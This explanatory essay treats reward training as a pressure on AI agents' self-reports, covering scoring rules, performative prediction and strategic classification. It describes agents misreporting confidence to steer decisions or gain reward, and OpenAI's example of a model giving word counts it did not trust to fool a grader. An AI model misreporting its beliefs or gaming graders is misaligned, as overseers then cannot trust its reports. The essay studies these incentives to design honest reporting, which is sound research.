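# Why agents trained for reward may misreport their own beliefs

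## What is a self-report, and what counts as distorting it?

An AI agent's self-report is any output meant to tell people what the agent believes, perceives, did or intends. A robot may display the obstacle it has detected, a language model may put a percentage next to its answer, and a coding assistant may say that it skipped a test. People want such reports because the network that makes the decisions is hard to interpret from the long lists of numbers inside it. But developers usually train these agents by reward, and this training can also shape the reports to earn more reward. The reports may then differ from what the agent represents as true.

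A hypothetical delivery agent drives a van. Every few minutes it chooses a road and a speed, and reports the probability that it will reach the customer by the promised time. Dispatchers leave the van alone when this probability is high, but when it is low they may warn the customer or send a second van to take some of the parcels. The agent earns one point for each parcel that arrives on time.

### Policy, reward and the report head

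An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a set of conditional probabilities, one for each available decision given each possible observation. For the van, that includes the probability of turning left given this traffic, this hour and this many parcels. A reward is a number that developers assign to what happens, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its average reward. In policy gradient methods, a common family, the agent samples some actions without being told which are correct. Software then adds up the reward that followed, and an update makes those actions more likely in proportion to that reward.

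Language models fit the same scheme. In the setting that *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes, the policy maps a prompt to a probability distribution over texts, and training raises the expected reward of texts sampled from that distribution. A standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A neural network turns its input into an action through a series of layers, and the middle layers can hold a good deal of information about the situation. Developers can attach a second output there and train it to state something people understand. This is a report head. A concept head names features of the situation ("opponent within range"), and a belief head gives probabilities ("on time: 0.7"). Joint training of the head and the policy minimises a weighted sum of two losses, a loss being a measure of how badly an output did:

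total loss = task loss + λ × report loss

The task loss rises as the agent does worse at its task, the report loss rises as the report departs from a label, and λ sets how much the report counts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used this sum for networks that grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify birds from photographs, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still uses it. The report's effect on training disappears as λ approaches zero, while a very large λ gives something close to a network that learns the concepts first and then the task. Koh's team chose a λ of 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds, the values with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high.

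Where the head sits in the network also matters, because even an accurate report may have little effect on the agent's decision. In a bottleneck, the rest of the network receives only the reported concepts, so a radiologist who changes "bone spur" from yes to no can change the arthritis grade. Nothing else in the network uses a side head's output, so editing it changes nothing else, as Koh and colleagues point out. The agents in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) have a side head called a "belief decoder", which predicts teammates' movements and rewards from the internal state that also feeds the policy. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) built an intermediate design for robots that play tag. Some of their policies receive the concepts plus a "residual", a channel for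 whatever the concepts leave out. They conjecture that the wider this channel, the less the policy has to rely on the concepts.

The labels come from different sources. Radiologists scored the ten features of each knee. The labels for the 112 bird attributes were noisy, so Koh's team took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. For the tag-playing robots, an expert supplied a function that computes the correct concepts from what a robot observes. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), which usually illustrates a belief with whether a door is locked, took the true answers from the simulated environment. For the van, a clock is enough to set the label, which is 1 for on time and 0 for late.

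None of these labels is measured from the network's own state. Oguntola and colleagues call their output a belief, but they train it to match the facts. A head can only use information that the network has, so a well-trained head will often report something close to the network's best estimate. But the report loss measures how well the report matches the world, and no term in it compares the report with whatever the policy is acting on.

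### Reports in words

A language model can report on itself in its ordinary output, so it doesn't need an extra head. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model write an answer and then a number from 0 to 1 for its confidence in that answer. Of the reports a model can make in words, this kind of stated confidence is the most similar to the van's report.

The chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer, is less clearly a self-report. Models write it because this improves their answers, but it becomes a self-report when developers read it to find out what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness, whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, from monitorability, whether a reader can use the text to tell if the model is taking dangerous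 actions.

A self-report can also be an admission after the fact. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can be asked for a second output after it has answered the user. This "confession" lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

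In one of OpenAI's examples, a model reports on the same piece of work several times. A user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model reasons in its chain of thought that exact counts are hard to ensure and that it should approximate, but it still puts a word count in brackets after each sentence of the letter. In its confession, it then lists the word-count instruction as one its answer failed to meet. The bracketed counts conveyed a certainty that the model's earlier reasoning lacked, and OpenAI treats them as an attempt to trick the grader.

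### Honest, truthful and mistaken

A report is honest if it matches what the agent represents as true or most likely, and truthful if it matches the world. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define this distinction precisely using causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for the reward. Arrows run from cause to effect, and an arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides. Friedl and colleagues draw two diagrams, one of the environment as it is and one as the agent takes it to be. Suppose someone asks for the value of a variable Y, and the agent, having observed o, answers y.

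- The answer is truthful if Y = y in the real environment.
- The answer is honest if P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′, where P is the probability in the agent's own diagram.

Their illustration is a football referee who must rule on offside from the linesmen's signals. The linesmen are right 99 times in 100, and when they err, the referee repeats their error, so his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he believes someone has bribed them, so he discounts their signal and disallows a good goal. Both referees made honest mistakes, the first because he lacked information and the second because he had a false picture of the world. A misreport would require a third referee, who thinks the player was onside but calls offside because he is rewarded for that call.

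A misreport, then, is a report that differs from the agent's belief because differing earned reward. An agent can misreport without planning to deceive, since updates that make highly rewarded outputs more likely can produce the difference on their own. A misreport can also be true. If the van's agent expects to be late but reports that it will be on time, it has misreported even if every light is green and it arrives on time.

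This makes misreports hard to count. In OpenAI's tests, which were built to provoke misbehaviour, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4 per cent. OpenAI says almost all of these misses came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its error. If so, they were mistakes rather than misreports. But the rate alone cannot establish that, because it would be the same if the model had known about its errors and hidden them. Someone has to judge, case by case, what the model had registered when it answered.

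Under some conditions honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues show that if an agent's observations are enough to identify Y, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof assumes, among other things, that the answer does not influence the environment in ways that affect the reward. The van violates this assumption, because dispatchers act on what it reports. Friedl and colleagues also prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent.

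The van also reports a probability, while the definition above covers a single best guess. Friedl and colleagues note that the definition has to change when the question is about the agent's credence (its degree of belief). The van's report is honest if it states the probability that the agent itself gives to arriving on time. Truthfulness is harder to judge from one trip, because the parcel is either late or not and a report of 0.7 matches neither outcome. Over many trips, truthfulness means that the reports match how often the van is on time, so about seven in ten trips with a report of 0.7 should end on time. Forecasters call such reports calibrated.

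### What "belief" can mean for a network

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has beliefs, which many people would dispute. Some sceptics argue that a language model doesn't know anything because it only predicts the next piece of text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's purpose with how it achieves that purpose. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans track the truth in some domains because doing so improves their fitness. A language model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

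Whether a given network does so is then an empirical matter, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look inside it. An internal representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards:

- accuracy: it is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer;
- coherence: it respects logic and survives rewording;
- uniformity: it works the same way across subjects;
- use: it guides what the model does.

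Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a classifier tracks truth. Earlier work re-examined probes, small models that read a network's internal state and classify statements as true or false. On one set of common facts, a probe scored over 80 per cent. Once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

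Another approach tests whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict its behaviour, without examining the network's internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They tested whether one hidden number per case could account for all 16 responses. For highly capable models, it largely could. A number inferred from some of the responses ranked the others correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90 per cent of that predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent.

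This is decent evidence that a strong model's stated probability helps predict how it will act. It is weaker evidence of honesty, because Smolin and Wilder use the stated probability to set the scale of the hidden number. If a model inflated every probability in the same way, their method would infer inflated beliefs and oddly high thresholds for action, and the stated probability would still look like an excellent measure. One can check for this in the thresholds, which Smolin and Wilder compare with the ones their prompts prescribed. They find a close match in the strongest of the three models they plot and larger departures in the weaker two. They also find that a model's belief about a case is not fixed. In the two models they tested for this, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on the chain of thought that preceded them.

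Not all philosophers will accept this as belief, and Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still decline to call it belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents would count as having beliefs under a wide range of theories, but notes that psychofunctionalists, who tie belief to how human minds specifically are organised, might disagree.

To judge distortion, we only need "belief" to mean the estimate that guides the agent's other decisions. If the van reports 0.9 but picks its roads and schedules its later stops as though the chance were 0.6, its report does not match its belief. If training also shifts the estimate, so that the van makes those choices as though the chance were 0.9, the report is honest but wrong.

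Economists' standard way to elicit such estimates from people is to pay for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for language models, since a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Reward in training resembles payment, but it changes the agent, whereas payment elicits a belief from someone whose preferences are already settled. What the agent learns to do for reward then has to carry over to occasions when no reward follows.

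### How reward can bear on a report

Suppose the van's own estimate is 0.6. Reward can affect the number it reports in three ways. First, someone may grade the report. Damani and colleagues, for example, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and subtract from the reward the squared gap between that outcome and the stated confidence. Second, someone may act on the report and so change the reward the agent later earns. If dispatchers send help to any van that reports less than 0.5, a report of 0.4 gets more parcels delivered on time than an honest 0.6. Everitt and colleagues find a similar incentive in question-answering systems, which can earn reward for a correct answer by making a self-fulfilling prophecy. Third, the report may share parameters with the policy, so that an update meant to improve the driving also changes the number. Oguntola and colleagues prevent this by letting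 only the belief loss, and not the reward, adjust the network that produces their agents' beliefs.

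## Why can a reward for accurate predictions produce inaccurate ones?

Grading a report for accuracy is a safe way to get honesty when the report has no effect on what it predicts. But when people act on the report, the same grading can give the highest score to a number the agent believes is wrong. A few lines of algebra about the van show this.

### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

A scoring rule turns a probability report and an outcome into a number. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster scores twice the probability it gave to whatever happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it gave. The van has only two outcomes, so if it reports a chance p of being on time, this works out as

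score = 1 − 2(y − p)²

where y is 1 if the van is on time and 0 if it is late. A report of 0.8 scores 0.92 on an on-time trip and −0.28 on a late one. Apart from the scale, this is the squared penalty that Damani and colleagues apply to a language model's stated confidence.

Suppose the van believes that its chance of being on time is q, and that nothing it reports will change that. Its expected score for reporting p is then

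S(p, q) = 1 − 2q + 4pq − 2p²

The slope of this expression with respect to the report p is 4(q − p). It is positive for reports below q and negative for reports above q, so the expected score peaks at p = q. Statisticians call a rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's own belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The quadratic rule is strictly proper because reporting p instead of the belief q lowers the expected score by 2(p − q)². The logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. Developers use the negative of this score as the loss when they train language models to predict text. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the van earned p points when on time and 1 − p points when late, a van that believed it had a 0.6 chance of being on time would maximize its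 expected score by reporting 1.

However, honest reports don't all have the same expected score. An honest van expects 1 − 2q(1 − q), which is 0.5 when its chances are even, 0.68 when q is 0.8, and 1 when it is certain. Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that a rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score of an honest report is a strictly convex function of the probabilities, meaning a curve that bends upward everywhere. Such a curve can't be flat, so under any strictly proper rule an honest forecaster expects a higher score in some situations than in others. This is harmless if the forecaster cannot affect which situation it is in.

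### When the report moves the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. One of its examples is a bank that rates a loan applicant as likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The van's report can work in a similar way. When it is low, dispatchers warn the customer, and some of the customers they warn go out. A higher report therefore makes it slightly more likely that the van reaches the customer by the promised time. Write f(p) for the chance, as the van itself sees it, once it has reported p, and suppose that

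f(p) = 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8)

Raising the reported probability by ten points then raises the actual chance by two. If the van reports 0.9, its chance is 0.82, and if it reports 0.7, its chance is 0.78. Only a report of 0.8 matches the chance that results from it. Such a report, where f(p) = p, is a fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a prediction can be best. A performatively stable prediction is the best response to the outcomes it brings about. If the van's chance is held at the level that follows from a stable report, no other report would score better. A performatively optimal prediction has the highest score when the chance can change with the report. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that under a strictly proper rule the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.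 When the chance is held at f(p), the best report is f(p), so p can be stable only if it equals f(p).

The van's stable report is thus 0.8. To find the optimal one, put f(p) in place of q in the expected score:

S(p, f(p)) = −0.28 + 2.16p − 1.2p²

The slope is 2.16 − 2.4p, which reaches zero at p = 0.9. A report of 0.9 therefore scores best, even though the van then has only a 0.82 chance of being on time.

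| Report | Chance of being on time | Score for reporting that chance honestly | Cost of the misreport | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 − 0.02 = 0.80 | 0.6800 | 0 | 0.680 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.7048 | 0.0128 | 0.692 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.7312 | 0.0512 | 0.680 |

Raising the reported probability from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the van's score by 0.0128 because the report is less accurate. It also raises the score by 0.0248, nearly twice as much, because the trip's outcome becomes more predictable. The quadratic rule rewards both accuracy and predictability without distinguishing between them. Even a report of 1, which claims certainty, would score exactly as well as the honest report of 0.8.

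Before simplification, the slope is 4(f(p) − p) + 0.2(4p − 2). The first term pulls the report towards the truth, and the second pushes it towards whichever outcome is already more likely. At the honest report of 0.8, the first term is zero and the second is 0.24, so exaggerating slightly raises the expected reward. The two terms cancel at a report of 0.9.

Perdomo and colleagues show the same result in general form with a biased coin. The chance of heads is 0.5 + μ plus ε times the amount by which the prediction exceeds 0.5. The stable prediction exceeds 0.5 by μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.24 and ε = 0.2, the coin matches the van example, so the stable prediction is 0.8 and the optimal one is 0.9.

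A lower report can also raise the van's chance of success, if dispatchers respond to it by sending help. Take f(p) = 0.8 − 0.2(p − 0.8), which still has its fixed point at 0.8. The best-scoring report is now about 0.76, while the van's real chance is about 0.81. The van understates its chance because a low report brings help, which makes success more predictable.

### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper rule there are worlds where a unique fixed point exists but some other report scores better. To study how often the best-scoring report is honest, they draw the function f at random from a broad family of smooth functions. They prove that the optimal report is a fixed point with probability zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1. For honesty to be optimal, either a small change in the report in at least one direction must have no effect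 on the outcome, or the report must be the one at which an honest forecaster's expected score is lowest, which for the quadratic rule means equal probabilities for all outcomes. A random f almost never satisfies either condition. However, the theorem doesn't establish a minimum size for the error, which could be as small as one part in a million.

For size they give a bound, which is easiest to read with two outcomes. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report p, the height of the bowl. If the optimal report lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

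p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The error grows with the influence of the report, f′(p), and with the steepness of the bowl, G′(p), which measures how much the forecaster gains from a more predictable outcome. It shrinks with the curvature, G″(p), which measures how heavy the penalty for a misreport is. For the van, these values are 0.2, 1.6 and 4, so the error is 0.2 × 1.6 / 4 = 0.08. With more outcomes, each term becomes the size of a vector or matrix, and the equation gives an upper limit on the error. If the influence is at most L, and L is below 1, the distance from the optimal report to the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − L) times that limit. For the van, this is 0.08 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.1, which equals the distance between the optimal report of 0.9 and the fixed point of 0.8.

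Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the formula for the error reduces to the influence times the report's distance from 0.5. A report with an influence of 0.02 can therefore be off by at most one percentage point, and the error is largest for confident reports because they are furthest from 0.5. The error also rises quickly with influence. If the van's fixed point stays at 0.8 but its influence rises from 0.2 to 0.3, its best report is 1, while the true chance is 0.86.

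The logarithmic rule produces a smaller error here because its penalty for false certainty has no limit. For the original van, the best report under this rule is about 0.855 and the true chance is 0.811, so the error is roughly half that under the quadratic rule. In general, the worst-case bound on the error is a little under half the quadratic rule's.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the quadratic rule to see what happens outside the worst case. With two outcomes and a linear f, the largest errors matched the bound for influences up to 0.5. Beyond that they fell, because when the outcome follows the report almost exactly, nearly any report is accurate. For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random worlds in which the true probabilities were a linear function of the reported ones, and 948 runs finished within the time limit. The optimal report was on average 0.100 away from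 the probabilities it brought about, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps. A distance of 0.100 would result, for example, from one probability being about seven percentage points too high and another seven too low. Half the errors were below 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138.

These random worlds respond strongly to forecasts. The regression line that Oesterheld and colleagues fit implies an average influence of about 0.56, nearly three times the van's, so 0.100 is a poor guide to a report that few people read. Their more useful finding is that the position of the fixed point mattered at least as much as the strength of the influence. The error correlated at 0.41 with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities and at 0.31 with the strength of the influence.

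### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

The formula suggests that a designer can reduce the error by choosing a bowl whose curvature is everywhere large compared with its steepness. This works when there are two outcomes. If G is an exponential curve, proportional to e^(Kp), the ratio of steepness to curvature is 1/K everywhere, so the designer can make it as small as desired by increasing K. Holding the van's error to one percentage point requires K = 20. The best report for the van is then 0.8125, and its true chance is 0.8025.

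The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With K = 20, the same small misreport reduces the expected reward about 3,000 times as much when the true chance is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. Training under this rule would give a network almost no incentive to learn the difference between 0.45 and 0.55. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees a small error has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among middling probabilities.

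The remedy fails with three or more outcomes. If the van can be early, on time or late, its possible reports form a triangle, and the bowl above that triangle has contour lines along which honest reports earn the same reward. The proof uses a world in which moving the report sideways along a contour pushes the true probabilities uphill, towards a more rewarding outcome. With two outcomes there is no sideways direction. For any given influence, every scoring rule therefore leaves some error in the worst case, and as the influence becomes small, this error shrinks no faster than the influence does. The proof shows only that this worst-case error is at least about 0.013 times the influence when the influence is weak, or around 0.0025 for one like the van's. The true minimum may be higher. The theorem rules out a scoring rule that makes honesty optimal in every world, but leaves open whether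 a good rule could make the error tolerable in most.

When several forecasts would be accurate, even an accurate forecaster may prefer some outcomes to others. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Predictions of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate. Under the quadratic rule their expected scores are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82, so the forecaster is indifferent between 10 and 90 per cent and prefers either to 60. An exponential rule whose expected score rises with the chance of a run would favour 90 per cent.

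Honest forecasts can be found even when people react to them. Economists argued about this for much of the last century, after Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that public forecasts could defeat themselves. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method for learning calibrated forecasts however people react, even if a tiny change in the forecast causes a jump in the outcome. The method may have to randomise its forecasts. But the paper also constructs cases in which a perfectly calibrated forecaster explains none of the variation in outcomes and has the largest possible prediction error among the forecasters under comparison. Calibration alone therefore cannot distinguish a forecaster that understands its subject from one whose forecasts have made the outcome as random as a coin toss.

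### Forecasts that steer a choice

Often a forecast affects the outcome because someone uses it to choose between options. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. No prediction is accurate for them, because any prediction above 70 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent, and any other leaves it at 90. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70 per cent, the closest the forecaster can get to 90 without triggering extra care, so these patients stay at the higher risk. Under the quadratic scoring rule, this prediction scores 0.74, while any prediction that triggers extra care scores less than 0.18.

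The unit could instead ask for two predictions, one for each option, and choose the option with the lower predicted mortality. An honest forecaster would predict 90 per cent mortality without extra care and 20 per cent with it. The patient would get the care, and the forecaster would expect a score of 0.68. But if the forecaster falsely predicts 95 per cent mortality with extra care, the unit withholds the care and the forecaster expects 0.82, because the outcome is more predictable at a 90 per cent risk than at 20 per cent. Nobody tests the false prediction, because the unit did not choose that option.

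Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010. In their example, one option has a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome and the other has a 25 per cent chance. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69. If the forecaster instead reports a 20 per cent chance for the better option, the decision maker takes the worse one and the forecaster expects a better score of −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both an honest forecast for the chosen option and the right choice.

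The incentive to misreport can arise without any difference in predictability. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues consider a manager who will hire one of two developers and pays experts for improving on the current forecasts. Those forecasts give developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An expert who believes the true figures are 70 and 80 cannot improve the forecast for B, and would earn nothing if the manager hired B. The expert profits by reporting 70 per cent for A and less than 70 per cent for B, so that the manager hires A and pays for the improved forecast.

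Their solution is a decision scoring rule, which accounts for how likely the decision maker was to take each option. The manager chooses partly at random, giving every option some chance, and divides the expert's score by the probability of the option taken. If an option had a 1 in 100 chance, the score is multiplied by 100 when the manager takes it. In expectation the probabilities cancel, so every prediction counts equally and the expert gains nothing by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues also prove that this randomness is necessary to make honesty about every option strictly the expert's best strategy. The manager must therefore sometimes hire the candidate who looks worse, and a hospital could hardly agree to choose treatments that way. As the chance of taking the worse-looking option approaches zero, the largest possible score grows without limit.

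### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's alternative uses two or more forecasters and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. These rewards add up to zero, so no forecaster benefits from a change that makes the outcome more predictable for all of them.

Suppose two fully informed forecasters advise the intensive care unit, which judges each option by the more favourable of their two predictions. If both are honest, the patient gets extra care and each forecaster nets zero. If one falsely claims that mortality with extra care is 95 per cent, the unit still sees the other's prediction of 20 per cent, gives the care, and scores both predictions. The false prediction scores worse by 2 × 0.75², so the forecaster who made it nets −1.125. If both make the same false claim, the unit withholds the care and each again nets zero, but either could gain 1.125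 by switching to the truth. Overstating the benefits of a bad option also fails, because the unit would choose that option and score the false prediction against the actual outcome.

The main theorem generalises this. With at least two forecasters, it is an equilibrium for all of them to report honestly, meaning that none can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that option are honest. The forecasters have no incentive to lie about the options not taken, but they also have no strict incentive to be exact about them. The decision maker can make honesty strictly best for other acceptable options by choosing at random among them, without risking a terrible one. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers should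 not expect the right incentive to appear by accident.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly initialised network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured the actions that looked best. Hudson included the effect of the forecasts on the decision in the training signal, so that models could learn to exploit it. Models trained on ordinary accuracy became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. But their average accuracy across all eight actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving.

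In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different forecasts from the same network removed this behavior faster and more fully than taking away the incentive did. This is encouraging, but the test environment was tiny, and the manipulation came from an unusual training signal that Hudson had added.

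The theorem also assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If an uninformed rival gives every outcome an equal chance, its logarithmic score is the same whatever happens. Subtracting that score therefore leaves the incentives unchanged, and the informed forecaster can again score higher by steering towards predictable options. Two forecasts from one network come closer to having equal information, and the experiment found no dishonesty when they differed slightly, but Hudson leaves the general case open. The options must also be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose leaves the forecaster free to influence the choice of dish.

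### What carries over to a report head

All these results describe a report that maximises expected score. A report head produces whatever its training has shaped it to produce, rather than choosing the report with the highest expected score. Whether training arrives at the van's 0.9 or its 0.8 depends on the procedure. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some common procedures settle on fixed points, while policy gradients on the score push towards the performative optimum. Hudson lists other ways a model could come to maximise its score: it might search over possible reports, developers or markets might select the models that score best, or habits learned on historical data might carry over to a setting where reports have consequences. The theory therefore describes how far and in which direction score-seeking would push a report, but it is not evidence that any particular head has moved.

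The report must also be able to change what it describes. Most concept heads cannot do this at the moment they report. A head's report does not affect whether an opponent is within range now or whether a knee has a bone spur. Nor does a confession affect whether the model has already broken an instruction. Predictions about the future can change what they describe, and some concept reports can steer an agent into situations where later labels are easier to get right. In these cases, the quantity to measure is how much the report influences the outcome. That influence will be small for a number that people glance at, but a fixed threshold, like the hospital's 70 per cent, can make it very large at the threshold.

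Developers can remove the influence by scoring only trips on which nobody sees the report. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI forecasters took a similar approach, asking for predictions about worlds the forecaster could not affect. An honest van would then report its chance of being on time if nobody read the report. Dispatchers would have to work out how that chance changes when they act on the report.

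Finally, the scoring theory assumes that the forecaster is rewarded only for accuracy and does nothing except report. But the van also earns a point for every parcel that arrives on time, and it can change how it drives to match its reports.

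## How much will an agent change its report, or its behaviour, to earn more?

An agent with its own task can gain from a misreport more directly than a forecaster can, because people may respond to a favourable report in ways that earn the agent reward. Computer scientists have studied this problem mainly in people, such as loan applicants who know what the bank looks for. Their theory gives a formula for how far an agent will shift its report. It also covers agents that change the facts to make their report true, which a pure forecaster can't do.

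### Jury and Contestant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects applicants according to their features. Contestant, an applicant, reads the rule and may change some features before applying, at a cost that both players know. For example, if a school admits children from homes with many books because such children do well, parents can fill an attic with unread books to get their child admitted.

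Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1. A Contestant with features x chooses the features y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f is Jury's rule and c is the cost of the change. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant makes the move only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants decisions that are right for the applicant's original features. Because Jury's rule changes the features that Jury goes on to see, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this game as a case of performative prediction.

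For a report head, the original features are the agent's belief, and the altered features are its report. The agent gains the reward that follows from the reader's response and is penalised by the report loss.

Hardt and colleagues find an efficient, nearly optimal rule for Jury when each set of features has its own price, so that going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The report loss depends instead on the distance between report and belief. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) offers a closer model, with spammers and tax evaders as examples. Their gain rises in proportion to the change they make, and what they lose by it can be the squared distance from their true features.

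### The size of a misreport

Suppose the delivery company credits each parcel to the van that delivers it. When the first van's report is low, dispatchers send a second van to take some of its parcels, so a higher report lets it keep more of them. Say that reward rises by β per unit of report r, and that the report loss is λ(r − b)², where b is the van's belief. Assume too that the report doesn't affect the van's chance of being on time, so that the incentives of the previous section play no part. The portion of the reward that depends on the report is then

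βr − λ(r − b)²

Its slope is β − 2λ(r − b), which reaches zero at

r = b + β/(2λ)

With β = 0.2 and λ = 1, every report is 0.1 too high, except that beliefs above 0.9 all produce a report of 1, the top of the scale. A van that believes its chance is 0.6 reports 0.7.

Developers can't observe b, so they score the report against the outcome. This adds λb(1 − b) to the expected loss whatever the report is, so the best report is still b + β/(2λ).

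The van loses almost nothing by exaggerating slightly, whereas a parent must pay full price for the first book. Raising an honest report by 0.01 incurs a penalty of 0.0001 and earns 0.002. Any β above zero therefore produces some misreport. The report that earns the van the most is off by ten percentage points, for a net gain of β²/(4λ), or 0.01 parcels.

The shift is inversely proportional to λ, so λ = 10 would reduce it to 0.01. But developers may want a small λ to help performance on the task, as Koh's team did when it used 0.01 for its bird classifier. That classifier earned nothing from how readers responded to its reports, but if the van had the same λ and a β of 0.2, it would always report 1.

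### What a reader can undo

A constant shift is fairly harmless. Dispatchers who know about it can subtract 0.1 from each report, and lose only the ability to distinguish among beliefs above 0.9. The correction doesn't lead the van to exaggerate more. If dispatchers act on r − 0.1, the van's gain falls by a constant, but raising the report by one unit still earns β, so the best report is unchanged.

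Reports are harder to interpret when β varies. Suppose a second van is available only on some days. On days without it, nobody can take the parcels, so β is 0 and the van reports its belief. On the other days β is 0.4, and its reports are 0.2 too high. A report of 0.7 may then come from a belief of 0.7 or 0.5, and someone reading the reports can't tell which unless they know the second van's schedule.

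Checking reports against outcomes doesn't solve this. If the two kinds of day are equally common among reports of 0.7, about 60 per cent of those trips end on time, and an analyst might relabel them all 0.6. The new figure would be calibrated, but 0.1 too low for half the trips and 0.1 too high for the rest. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, notes a similar limit in the wider theory. Even a decision-maker who knows the subjects' gains and costs, and sees both the altered features and the true outcome, generally can't recover the original features.

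A bonus for reaching a threshold also destroys information. Suppose the van gets a bonus of 0.04 whenever it reports at least 0.5, and that λ is 1. Raising its report from its belief b to 0.5 loses it (0.5 − b)² of reward, which is less than 0.04 if b is above 0.3. The van therefore reports exactly 0.5 for every belief between 0.3 and 0.5, and reports honestly below 0.3 and above 0.5. Dispatchers would see no reports between 0.3 and 0.5 and many at 0.5, and they could not use subtraction to recover the different beliefs behind the reports of 0.5.

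To reach a threshold, an agent will shift its report by up to the square root of the bonus divided by λ. Cutting the bonus to a quarter of its size, 0.01, therefore only halves the maximum shift, to 0.1.

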